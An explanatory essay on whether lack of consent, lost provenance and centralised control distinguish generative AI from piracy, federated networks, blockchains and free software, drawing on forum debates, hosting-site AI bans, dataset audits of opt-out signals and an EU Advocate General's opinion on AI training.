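# Whether consent, data provenance and centralised control set generative AI apart from decentralised technologies

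## What is being compared, and the argument for a difference

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from large collections of existing work. Decentralised technologies, such as file-sharing networks, federated social networks and blockchains, are systems that many independent parties run and in which nobody can set the rules for everyone. Free software is usually grouped with them. Many people who defend these technologies reject generative AI. They say that companies built it from work taken without permission, that it conceals where the work came from, and that a few firms control it. Their opponents reply that file sharing also copies work without permission, so anyone who accepts one and condemns the other must identify a relevant difference.

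A 2026 exchange on Lemmy, a discussion network of independently run servers that swap posts, covers most of the dispute. A self-described anarchist who downloads and shares pirated books was shocked to learn that a piracy-friendly Lemmy server also accepts generative AI. The poster, whose complaint was not about copyright, compared a pirated copy of *The Lord of the Rings* with Meta's use of Anna's Archive, a shadow library (an online collection of books and papers copied without the rightsholders' permission). The pirated book still has its title and author on it, and its reader can quote it, share it with a daughter and perhaps buy a copy later. The output of a model trained on the same book credits nobody, so its readers cannot trace it to the original.

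Most of the replies came from people who share the poster's politics. The longest was by a doctoral student in mathematical systems theory, who did not object to the copying. The student objected that companies gathered human knowledge without paying, put it behind a paywall, and now disclose neither the training data nor the finished model. The student would welcome an individual who trained a model on the whole of Anna's Archive, as long as that person released everything and did no ecological harm. The student was also untroubled by missing credit, because mathematicians do not cite their calculus textbook whenever they use calculus, and a metal album draws on dozens of bands it does not credit. Another reply went through the poster's complaints and attributed nearly all of them to corporations.

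Hong (2026), in *Histomat of F/OSS*, makes this reply most fully. Hong, a free-software developer, wants models to learn from his code and objects only when they become a company's exclusive property. He calls this enclosure, meaning that a common resource has been made private. A commentary with the same title quotes him with approval but partly restores the consent requirement he had dropped, holding that nobody should take training material without its creators' knowledge or participation. So even people who accept the technology can treat consent and ownership as separate issues.

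One thread illustrates a way of reasoning but isn't evidence of how common it is. On the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2026), in *Well thought out and sensible position overall*, complained about people who want copyright abolished yet call AI training theft, and another reader asked whether these were the same people. Some are, such as lumi, who posts on a different federated server and wants copyright abolished and generative AI banned.

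Free-software organisations are also divided. In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts software projects, voted 358 to 144 to bar "vibe-coded" projects, meaning those largely written by AI. Codeberg's *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* explains the decision. (LLMs are large language models, which produce text and code.) A month later SourceHut (2026), a smaller host, adopted a broader ban on new content written with generative AI. The volunteers who make the Debian operating system rejected a ban, which needed a three-to-one majority and lost by 144 to 257. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits the tools (Debian, *General Resolution*, 2026).

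SourceHut objects on grounds of both consent and control. It says AI developers take open-source code "by force", ignore its licences, and charge rent for the output of models owned by private corporations. But it names the climate as its biggest concern. Codeberg adds the rising price of hardware and the strain on volunteers who must review machine-written contributions. Any of these last three concerns might justify a ban by itself, whether or not the arguments about consent, provenance and control hold.

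### How a generative model is made

Developers first collect data by running programs called crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk, a practice known as scraping. The question of permission arises at this stage, before any training takes place. A more mundane complaint is that crawlers read pages unnecessarily. Codeberg lets anyone download its code with a single command, yet crawlers try to read every page on the site, including every filtered view of every list and every past version of each file.

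Next, staff and software filter the data, removing duplicates and harmful material and trying to balance topics and languages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, careful work at this stage can also reduce copyright and privacy violations and improve the record of where data came from. Whether that record exists therefore depends partly on what developers choose to keep.

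The model then learns by adjusting the connections between a vast number of simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. For text, the model predicts how a passage continues, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second round of training, which uses smaller sets of examples and ratings from people or automatic checks, teaches the model to answer questions usefully.

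Training produces a file of weights. Each work's contribution is spread across a great many of them, and none carries an author's name, so nobody can open the file and look up a book. However, *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports the Office's finding that some models can reproduce training material word for word or nearly so, which specialists call memorisation.

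Finally, the developer turns the weights into a service by adding a chat window, safety filters and other software. It then either keeps the weights and sells access (a closed model) or publishes them for anyone to download (an open-weight model). Some developers describe their methods in detail, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about most of the advanced models, whose developers disclose limited and inconsistent information about training data. The programmer Armin Ronacher complains that Anthropic trained its models on public works but blocks open-source projects that try to learn from those models.

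### The technologies on the other side

BitTorrent, the best-known file-sharing system, splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads the file also uploads the pieces they already have. No central server needs to hold a copy. The system works the same way whether or not the author has agreed to the sharing.

Federated networks such as Lemmy and Mastodon consist of separate servers whose users can read and reply to each other's posts. Each operator makes the rules for one server, so a server that welcomes generative AI can share a network with servers that forbid it. The operator of the server that shocked the anarchist also founded AI Horde, through which volunteers lend their graphics cards to run models. *The Birth of Haidra and the Join With Nivenly* describes AI Horde as the layer between those volunteers' machines and the programs people use.

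A blockchain is a shared record, often of payments. Many computers hold identical copies and add to it by common rules, so no bank or company keeps the master version. Bitcoin was the first, and Vitalik Buterin proposed a more general one, Ethereum, in 2013. According to the publisher's description of Buterin's *Proof of Stake*, the ambition is to replace government and corporate power with power that users share.

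Free software has a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and pass on the program. Many of these licences are "copyleft", which means that whoever distributes a changed version must grant others the same freedoms. A single person may be in charge of a free-software project, so it is decentralised only in the sense that dissatisfied users can copy the code and carry on without that person.

Copyleft works through copyright, which makes it harder to claim that its supporters simply oppose copyright. Hong reads the history of the GPL, the main copyleft licence, as a series of attempts to close gaps. The 1991 version dealt with companies that shipped programs without the readable source code. A 2007 version dealt with devices whose locks stopped owners from running modified code. The AGPL, a sister licence from the same year, dealt with companies that avoided the rules by offering the software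 as an online service. Hong sees AI training as the next gap, and he would close it with a licence that permits training if the developer documents the data and releases the weights.

### What "decentralised" can mean

Decentralisation can mean several things that need not occur together. Buterin's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean* (2017) distinguishes three types. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many physical computers make up a system and how many can fail before it stops. Political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations control those computers. Logical decentralisation concerns whether the system behaves as one object or as a swarm, which Buterin tests by asking whether both halves would keep working if the system, including its users, were cut in half.

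BitTorrent passes that test, but a blockchain fails it because everyone must agree on one current state of the record, even though many parties own the machines and no one controls them all. A content delivery network, which stores copies of websites around the world to speed them up, is laid out like BitTorrent, but one company controls it.

*The Four Horsemen of Centralization*, published by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), responds that "decentralised" should be used only in its political sense, since engineers already have terms such as "fault tolerant" for the other senses. This is mostly right for a moral comparison, because a closed model may run in data centres on three continents and still be controlled by one board of directors. Location still matters somewhat because, as Buterin observes, putting the machines in one place often leads to centralised control.

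Within the political sense, owning the machines is different from making the rules. Codeberg and SourceHut each run their own platform, but Codeberg's members voted on its AI policy, while SourceHut's staff consulted their community and then made the decision themselves. SourceHut also reminded users who disagreed that its software is free and that they could set up a copy elsewhere.

| System | Where the machines are | Who owns them | Who decides |
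|---|---|---|---|
| BitTorrent | Wherever users are | The users | Each user, about what to share |
| Lemmy | Many separate servers | Many operators | Each operator, for one server |
| A blockchain | Many computers, often in many countries | Many participants | Participants, by adopting or refusing changes to the software |
| Codeberg | One organisation's hardware | The association | Its members, by vote |
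| A closed model | Large data centres | The developer or its suppliers | The developer |
| An open-weight model | Wherever someone runs a copy | Whoever runs it | The developer until release, then each user for their own copy |

These entries describe the design. In practice, power can become concentrated even where the design distributes it, as has sometimes happened among the companies that maintain blockchains.

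### The argument in six steps

The charge of inconsistency is that someone condemns only one of two practices that look alike, and so must point to a relevant difference between them. Those who accept this burden argue roughly as follows.

1. Generative AI uses people's work without their consent.
2. It hides or destroys provenance, the record of whose work it used and on what terms.
3. It is under centralised control.
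4. Decentralised technologies do not share these features.
5. These features matter morally.
6. So a person may accept decentralised technologies and reject generative AI without inconsistency.

Premise 1 can be challenged on the facts, because some developers train only on licensed or public-domain material. It can also be challenged on what counts as consent. Free-software licences allow use for any purpose, and Hong points out that the Open Source Definition, the standard such licences are expected to meet, rules out restrictions on fields of endeavour. Programmers who chose those licences may therefore have already agreed to training, or they may have agreed only to uses they could foresee, on conditions that AI developers ignore.

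Premise 2's claims about hiding and destroying provenance need different evidence. A developer hides provenance when it knows what it used and will not say, and it could fix this by publishing a list. The claim that provenance is destroyed is about training itself, because even a complete list of the books would not reveal which of them lay behind a particular sentence. A critic can answer the first claim by pointing to developers who do publish. The critic can answer the second by saying, with the doctoral student, that people absorb influences uncredited all the time, or that a system which looks things up before answering can cite what it found. In software, the loss of provenance undermines copyleft. Codeberg uses the term "license laundering" for cases where a model regenerates copyleft code and the duty to share is lost, and SourceHut cites a rewrite of a library called chardet as an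 example.

Open-weight models are the obvious counterexample to premise 3. Defenders of the premise can reply that someone with a very large budget still decided what those models learned, so the dispute depends on which of the powers in the table counts as control. Another question is whether centralisation is inherent in the technology or results only from how companies have funded it so far.

If premise 4 means that decentralised technologies have none of the three features, the poster's pirated *Lord of the Rings* refutes it, since Tolkien's estate did not consent to the copy. A weaker reading is that these technologies do not have all three features together. The pirated novel does not refute that reading, but lack of consent alone can then no longer distinguish generative AI from decentralised technologies. The distinction has to rest on provenance, control or the combination of features.

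Premise 5 is the moral one, and some critics of AI would rather replace the list of premises than defend it. One commenter told cypherpunks2 that the issue had always been power and class, not copyright, since large companies once used copyright to impoverish people and now use AI to do the same. cypherpunks2 granted that this was a consistent worldview but denied that it made "copying is never theft" compatible with "AI companies are stealing", and listed three positions that would be consistent: that taking from the powerful may sometimes be justified when the reverse is not, that a rule that binds individuals should bind companies as well, or that copyright is a bad institution that for now restrains a worse one. Each needs its own defence, and another commenter disputed the assumption behind all three, arguing that weaker copyright helps everyone because anyone may then train a model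 at home.

The conclusion is modest, and objections to it concern its scope. It shows that a person who judges the two differently is not being inconsistent, but not that generative AI is wrong on balance; even SourceHut concedes that LLMs find real security bugs. It also doesn't apply to a model that lacks the three features. The poster on Lemmy went further, arguing that much of the objection would still hold against a free model running on a single home graphics card, because such tools isolate people from one another and make them easier to predict. Neither claim is among the argument's premises.

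## Consent to the use of published work

The argument's first premise is that generative AI uses people's work without their consent. Consent is permission that makes an otherwise wrongful use acceptable, as when a patient agrees to surgery that would otherwise be assault. It does this only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, agrees to something with a definite scope, and can withdraw her agreement. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets nearly the same conditions. It requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time.

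Suppose an illustrator posts fifty drawings on a portfolio site in 2015, hoping for commissions, and accepts the site's terms without reading them. Some years later, with the drawings still online, companies use them and billions of other pictures to train image generators. The question here is only whether she consented, which does not settle whether the companies wronged her, because some uses of a person's work need no permission.

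### Four conditions and one illustrator

She lacked the relevant information. In 2015 no company sold a program that could draw a picture from a written description. She knew that people would look at her drawings, that some would save copies, and that search engines would show thumbnails. She might even have heard that researchers used web pictures to teach computers to recognise cats. But she had no reason to expect software that could produce new drawings in her style for her own clients. A defender of the companies can answer that she has known about such software since about 2022 and has left the drawings up, but much of the copying had already happened by then.

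Whether she consented freely is harder to judge. Nobody forced her to post, although an illustrator without an online portfolio would have lost work. A hard choice doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since a patient with only one treatment available can still agree to it. The problem is that nobody offered her a choice about training. She could only accept or reject the site's terms as a whole, and the companies that later copied her drawings never approached her.

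An artist who posts her drawings on a website clearly agrees to what is needed to display them, which includes storing them, resizing them for different screens and letting visitors download copies. A later use falls outside that agreement if she had no reason to think of it and it differs from the expected uses in a way she would care about. Training generative AI on the drawings meets the first condition, and most of the disagreement is about whether it meets the second.

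Withdrawal works only in part. Large picture datasets usually consist of links and captions, so each new user has to download the pictures. If the illustrator deletes a drawing, later users find a dead link. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, audited one such dataset and could no longer download about 23 percent of the pictures in their samples. But anyone who downloaded the drawing earlier still has it. A trained model also keeps whatever it learned from her drawings, and its developer cannot simply remove that from the weights. The developer could retrain the model without her drawings, but at great expense.

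### Whether publishing is tacit consent

Some argue that an illustrator who publishes work on the open web tacitly consents to its use, through conduct or silence rather than a signed agreement. John Locke used the idea of tacit consent in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) to explain why a government may bind people who never promised to obey it. He held that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language cannot really choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

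A. John Simmons's "Tacit Consent and Political Obligation" (1976) sets out when silence counts as consent. In its example, the chairman of a board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, and everyone has therefore agreed. Their silence counts as consent because the members know that it will, they know how long they have to object, and objecting is easy and would do them little harm.

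The illustrator's silence fails most of these tests. Nobody announced that silence would count as an answer, and she never learned when a crawler would copy the page. For years there was no recognised way to object specifically to AI training. Today she can object to some companies easily, but she has to give something up to object to others.

Simmons also separates acts that express consent from acts that only reveal an attitude, such as a willingness to agree if asked. A neighbour who would have lent her bicycle if asked has not consented to someone taking it. Defenders of scraping sometimes rely on acts of the second kind when they say that people who post publicly don't mind. Many of them may not mind, and a survey could find out, but it would not show that they had consented.

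A more promising defence is that the illustrator had already agreed to training, if training is a form of learning. She wanted strangers to look at her drawings, and she knew that art students learn by copying other people's lines, without payment or credit. The weak point of this defence is that consent to an act under one description doesn't carry over to other descriptions, even when they are true of the same act, as Onora O'Neill points out in "Some Limits of Informed Consent" (2003). "Studying my drawings" and "copying my drawings to build a product that sells drawings" might both describe training, and she may have agreed only to the first.

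The defender therefore has to show that the differences would not have mattered to her, but at least two probably would have. An art student needs years to learn her style and then becomes one more competitor, whereas a model can serve every client at once. The other difference is what she gets in return. According to *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026), the Advocate General whose opinion on AI appears below described the older web as a bargain in which sites accepted crawling in exchange for visitors. A search engine that copied her drawings sent people to her page, but an image generator may give them no reason to visit it.

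Authors differ on how others may use their published work, so the fact that a work is public doesn't show whether its author would object to a particular use. Hong welcomes training on his code, and some artists post their work for anyone to use however they like. But some Bluesky users objected in 2024 when a machine-learning researcher collected a million public posts, even though the platform is designed to be open.

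### Outputs that nobody can foresee

Asking people directly would solve much of this, but perhaps not all of it. Giada Pistilli and Bruna Trevelin argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) that someone can agree to the use of her data for training but cannot meaningfully agree to the outputs. They call this the scope problem. A model can produce an unlimited number of outputs, in response to requests that nobody has made yet, and other people decide how to use and spread them. The problem is worse because consent happens at one moment while the model's uses keep changing, and because a person who freely agrees may lose control over how others represent her, which reduces the autonomy she exercised by agreeing.

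If nobody could consent to unforeseeable results, much ordinary consent would be invalid too. Patients give tissue to medical biobanks for research that no one has yet designed, and programmers who choose a free-software licence accept even uses that they would hate. They know that they are agreeing to something open-ended, and that seems to be enough. Biobank donors also have some protection afterwards, because an ethics committee usually reviews later studies, whereas a developer that publishes its model's weights has no such say over later uses.

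Consent to training is still possible despite the scope problem, but it has to meet a higher standard. If the illustrator ticked a box marked "allow AI training", she would know that her work would be copied, but not whether customers could ask for pictures in her style by name, or whether the model could produce pornography that looks like her work. An agreement could cover these points, for example by allowing one model for a fixed number of years and excluding requests that name her, but her silence since 2015 sets no terms.

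### Authored work and personal data

Pistilli and Trevelin are mainly concerned with personal data, which raises a different question of consent than authored work does. The illustrator has a claim over a drawing because she made it, whereas a person has a claim over personal data because it is about them. Suppose one of the fifty drawings is a portrait of a neighbour, with his name and street in the caption. She can license the drawing, but she cannot consent for him to the use of his face and address, and he has no say over her brushwork. If she sells the copyright, the buyer controls licensing, but nobody can buy the neighbour's rights under the GDPR.

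Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, in *The Great Scrape* (2024), argue that scraping breaks nearly every main principle of privacy law. These principles include getting consent, collecting no more data than needed, stating the purpose in advance and not reusing data for something else. Scrapers have treated anything publicly visible as free to take, and some American privacy statutes encourage this by exempting publicly available information. Solove and Hartzog respond that people keep privacy interests in facts that others can see, because scattered details do little harm until someone gathers them into one file.

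"The Great Scrape", by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes judging scraping roughly by whether it serves the public interest, rather than asking everyone for consent. Solove has argued for years that people cannot manage their privacy one agreement at a time, since there are too many agreements and nobody can predict how the data will be combined. European practice also relies less on consent than the GDPR's definition might suggest. Companies that train on people's posts often invoke "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires no consent but gives people a right to object.

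### How someone can refuse

The illustrator now has several tools for keeping her drawings out of future models. None of them was available in 2015 in a form meant for AI training, and someone else controls most of them.

The oldest is robots.txt, a small text file at the root of a website, which Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. A compliant crawler fetches this file first, looks for its own name or for an asterisk that stands for all crawlers, and stays out of the folders listed there. Crawlers can skip this step, and the 2022 standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Lee and colleagues note that German law makes them enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research. For the illustrator, the larger problem is that only the portfolio site's administrator can edit the file. The file also controls only visits, so it has no effect on copies that a permitted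 crawler has already made.

An artist can put a refusal in the image file itself. Image files can carry metadata in a format called EXIF, which records details such as the camera, the date and the copyright owner, and newer standards add fields for refusing data mining. Unlike robots.txt, this metadata travels with the picture, but many platforms strip it on upload, and a screenshot loses it. A visible watermark lasts longer but spoils the picture. Some sites attach the refusal to the page instead. The art site DeviantArt introduced a "noai" tag in November 2022, and at first artists had to request it. After a day of protest, the site applied the tag to everyone's work by default.

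If the terms of service of an artist's portfolio site forbid visitors to scrape it, they protect her even if she has never read them. But the terms also give the site itself a licence to her drawings, and platforms can widen that licence later, as X did in November 2024 when its new terms expressly covered AI training. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes users who have consented on paper without fully knowing it, because the details are in long legal documents. An artist who dislikes the new terms can close her account, but she then loses her audience. This is a milder version of the choice Hume described, in which a man carried aboard a ship asleep must obey the captain or jump into the sea.

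Since October 2024, Penguin Random House has printed a notice on its copyright pages forbidding the use of its books to train AI. Human readers can understand the notice, but a crawler may never look for it. This has become a legal problem in the European Union, where the law calls for refusals covering online material to be machine-readable. Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code* contrasts a Hamburg court that treated a refusal as a declaration to people with an Amsterdam court that treated it as a protocol for machines. On appeal in December 2025, a higher court in Hamburg took a stricter line than the first Hamburg court.

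### Opt-in and opt-out

All these tools assume an opt-out rule, which allows use until the owner refuses, rather than an opt-in rule, which requires the owner's consent first. The EU has an opt-out rule for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* explains that Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits such mining without consent unless the owner has prohibited it in machine-readable form. The law firm adds that few sites have adopted the technical standard for such refusals and that most content carries no refusal. In practice, training is therefore presumed lawful for most of the web.

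The main argument for opt-out is practical. A dataset may contain billions of items whose owners nobody can identify, and asking every owner for permission would cost more than most projects could afford. Web search also developed on an opt-out basis, and few people regret it. Loakman and Lin also mention the worry that developers in countries with stricter rules would fall behind rivals elsewhere.

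Under an opt-out system, the number of people who consent depends largely on the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online about organ donation. When participants had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate, and when they had to opt out, 82 percent remained donors. A third group had to choose without a default, and 79 percent agreed. Opt-out was defensible for organ donation because its result was close to what people chose without a default. Defending opt-out for AI training in the same way would require evidence that most authors would agree if asked.

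Lee and colleagues favour opt-in, partly because many owners do not know about scraping and training. Someone who has never heard of a practice cannot opt out of it, so her silence fails Simmons's test.

### What the signals in training data show

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, was the first large study of these signals over time. It compared the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains behind three collections of training text across several years. Restrictions rose quickly between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt files fully closed off about 5 percent of the text in C4, one of the three collections, and 28 percent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45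 percent of C4. The two often conflicted, with a site's terms forbidding what its robots.txt allowed.

In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. That year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, also set up a working group to agree on one way of stating preferences about how AI uses published work.

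Lee and colleagues studied pictures as Longpre's team had studied text. They examined CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to captioned pictures, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Users had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times by July 2025, and it overlaps heavily with the dataset behind the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers took two subsets, kept the entries with English captions, and downloaded the pictures that were still available, about 4.8 million in the smaller subset and 47.7 million in the larger.

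They first looked for copyright notices in the captions, in any text visible in the pictures, and in the EXIF fields. In the larger subset, 1.22 million pictures, or about 2.6 percent, had a notice, which suggests roughly 122 million in all of CommonPool. The three searches found mostly different pictures, and about nine in ten of the marked pictures had the notice in the EXIF fields.

Watermarks were more common. The researchers checked a single random sample of 955 CommonPool pictures by eye and found watermarks on 106, which puts the share in the whole dataset between 9 and 13 percent. Software does not find watermarks reliably, so a developer who wanted to respect them would have struggled to do so. One detector caught 96 percent of the watermarks in a standard test but only about half of those in the CommonPool sample, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had no watermark.

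The team then read the terms of service of the fifty domains that supplied the most pictures to the smaller subset. Some 60 percent of the pictures from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. The fifty domains supply only about 45 percent of the subset's pictures, so this figure doesn't cover most of the subset. Nearly all of the prohibitions are general and don't mention AI.

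The robots.txt files were more specific. For each crawler, the table shows how many pictures come from sites with a rule for it, and what share of those pictures come from sites that block it completely.

| Crawler | Pictures whose sites have a rule for it | Completely shut out |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 578,498 | 93.1% |
| All crawlers (asterisk) | 475,139 | 3.9% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 353,324 | 88.8% |
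| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 301,344 | 87.0% |
| Google's image crawler | 224,268 | 0.0% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 224,200 | Nearly 100% |

Administrators who named an AI crawler in robots.txt nearly always blocked it, while still allowing Google's image search. They evidently distinguish between the two uses, which counts against treating permission for one as permission for both. The blocks may achieve little, however. Someone who downloads CommonPool fetches the images with a program that doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or ClaudeBot, so rules against those names don't apply to it. Common Crawl does obey robots.txt, yet many sites in the dataset now ban its crawler. Lee and colleagues suspect that these sites added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. If so, the dataset continued to direct downloaders to sites that had withdrawn consent.

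These figures still don't count refusals by artists. A copyright notice asserts ownership and isn't specific to training. A platform that bans scraping may be protecting its own business, and its users may disagree with the ban. CommonPool records where each picture is stored but not the page it appeared on, so the researchers sometimes read the terms of a storage company instead of those of the site the artist chose. Someone else may also have reposted the picture. There is strong evidence that developers collected material despite many objections, but much weaker evidence of how many of the people who made the pictures objected.

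### What people say when asked

In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked people whether AI companies should be able to train on publicly available data, such as social media posts and videos, without explicit informed consent. They received 336 responses and excluded some, including those from self-described practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI as low. Of the remaining 76 practitioners from universities and industry, 64 percent were opposed and 31 percent in favour. Of the remaining 212 members of the public, 90 percent were opposed and 4 percent in favour.

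The 90 percent figure is not a reliable measure of general public opinion. The researchers recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys, and people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond. Between 60 and 70 percent of respondents were European, more than half were born between 1981 and 1996, and all of them read English. Technology was the most common field among the public respondents, at 30 percent. The public respondents were also more pessimistic about AI than those in a much larger Pew Research Center survey of Americans. Only 10 percent expected AI's long-term effect to be good, compared with 17 percent in the Pew survey.

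The question's wording also limits what the survey shows. It asked about "publicly available data", which includes both authored work and personal data. It also asked about companies, so some answers may reflect distrust of companies more than a view about consent. A person can oppose training without consent and still agree when asked, so the survey supports asking people first but doesn't predict how many would refuse. Even so, only a very large correction for the skewed sample would turn 90 percent opposition into the general willingness that the argument from tacit consent requires. The practitioners' answer supports the same conclusion, even though they have more to gain from easy access to data.

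### The Advocate General's opinion

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union concerns the legal effect of a publisher's silence. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs free news sites funded by advertising. It accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Advocates General who advise the Court's judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

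Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the question about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use that the publisher's special right covers. He added, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional.

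The permission has limits. Developers may not harvest obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), so a developer that trained on Anna's Archive could not rely on the exception. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers can also opt out. European law would therefore let developers train on the illustrator's drawings unless she or the portfolio site had refused in the proper form. This way of refusing did not exist when she posted them, because the directive dates from 2019.

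Szpunar was stricter about chatbots that fetch an article while answering a question. Anyone may repeat facts, but a chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that Like Company's only example probably does not meet that test. It was a summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini had invented much of the summary, including the dimensions of a pool.

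Google had also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone implicitly agrees to this use. Szpunar rejected this argument, partly because Google uses the same crawlers for search and for its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. In Simmons's terms, refusing would harm the publisher too much for silence to count as consent. Szpunar takes a similar view of publishing in a second opinion, on a Belgian law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026), an online service's reuse of an article that a publisher has already put online is a separate act that falls within the publisher's exclusive right.

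His approval of training therefore does not rest on consent. The exception makes consent unnecessary unless the owner has reserved her rights. It would apply even to an author who hated the idea of training but had never heard of the reservation. The opinion is not evidence that authors agreed to training, although it does support the view that training needs no agreement.

Schrepel, a competition scholar, finds the opinion inconsistent about publishers' power to refuse the use of their work. Szpunar holds that his reading gives publishers a strong bargaining position because chatbots need news and publishers can withhold it, but he also explains that a publisher that blocks the crawlers may lose its place in search results. Schrepel points out that a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can turn to another, while the publisher may lose most of its readers. This criticism applies to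 chatbots that fetch live articles. Publishers lose less by blocking crawlers that only gather training data, such as GPTBot.

The opinion doesn't bind the Court, although the judges often follow such advice. They began deliberating when Szpunar delivered the opinion and had not ruled by late November 2026. If they accept his advice on admissibility, their judgment will not answer the questions about training.

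## Whether training without permission wrongs authors

Whether training on an illustrator's work without her consent wrongs her depends on whether she had a right that training would violate. Riding a neighbour's bicycle requires her permission, for example, but looking at it doesn't.

Artists have always learned from each other's work without asking. If an artist's claim over her drawings is strong enough to stop a company from training on them, it may also be strong enough to stop an art student from studying them, and hardly anyone would accept that. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) says the central challenge is to find a property right that restricts AI training without restricting human learning and creativity.

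### Theft of labour

Artists who protest against image generators usually call them theft. *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) distinguishes several things they might mean by this and rejects most of them as the main complaint.

An open letter by artists, journalists and academics called the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history". A heist deprives the owner of the work, but the artists still have their pictures, and Goetze treats the phrase as a figure of speech.

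Plagiarism means taking credit for someone else's work. A user may pass off a picture that the generator has memorised as new, but such cases are uncommon. A student who hands in a generated picture for a digital painting class is deceitful in the same way as one who pays a friend to paint it. Handing in the picture would not be deceitful if the assignment was to write a good prompt.

Theft of style is harder to dismiss. Soon after Stable Diffusion came out, users found they could get high-quality fantasy scenes by adding the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their prompts. Stability AI, which developed the model, disabled this for his work only after he objected. He and other artists say that demand for their commissioned work has fallen. Goetze takes the harm seriously but accepts that novices also imitate artists they admire, so the harm may show only that some people use generators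 badly.

Goetze's central charge is theft of labour. A digital artist explained it by imagining robots that fly to a farmer's field, harvest the wheat without consent and deliver it to bakers. The bakers do real work and make real bread, but the farmer gets nothing. Such theft differs from exploitation as Karl Marx described it, in which workers have only their labour to sell and receive less than its full value. Artists own their tools, and they never sold their labour to AI developers.

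Goetze uses John Locke's theory of property to support the comparison. Locke held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so someone who mixes her labour with material that nobody owns comes to own the result. The illustrator makes her drawings from ideas, stories, techniques and old works in the public domain. Nobody owns these materials, so she owns the drawings. A developer who takes them has no more right to use them in a model than a baker has to use stolen grain in a cake.

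The weak step is from owning a work to controlling its use in training. A homeowner can keep people out of her house but can't stop passers-by from sketching it, and Locke's theory leaves open whether training is more like entering the house or sketching it. In *The AI Copyright Trap*, Craig (2025) argues against copyright as a remedy and warns of a related mistake, the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy.

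Goetze recognises that if using an owned work without permission is theft, then every artist who learned from living artists is a thief. But if the artists' borrowing is innocent because the owners lose nothing, the AI developer's is innocent too. Goetze therefore defines theft as using something without the consent of a person who has a claim to it, whether or not that person loses anything. The argument then depends on why training needs consent when an artist's borrowing doesn't.

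Part of the answer is that artists expect other artists to draw on their work, and most welcome it. No such understanding covered bulk collection for training, so developers had to ask for permission. Goetze compares this to people telling Facebook about their lives to keep in touch with friends, then finding that the company has used the information to target advertisements. The comparison explains why permission for an old use doesn't cover a new one, but not why the new use needs permission at all. Search engines also began copying the web in the 1990s without any such understanding, and few people accuse them of theft.

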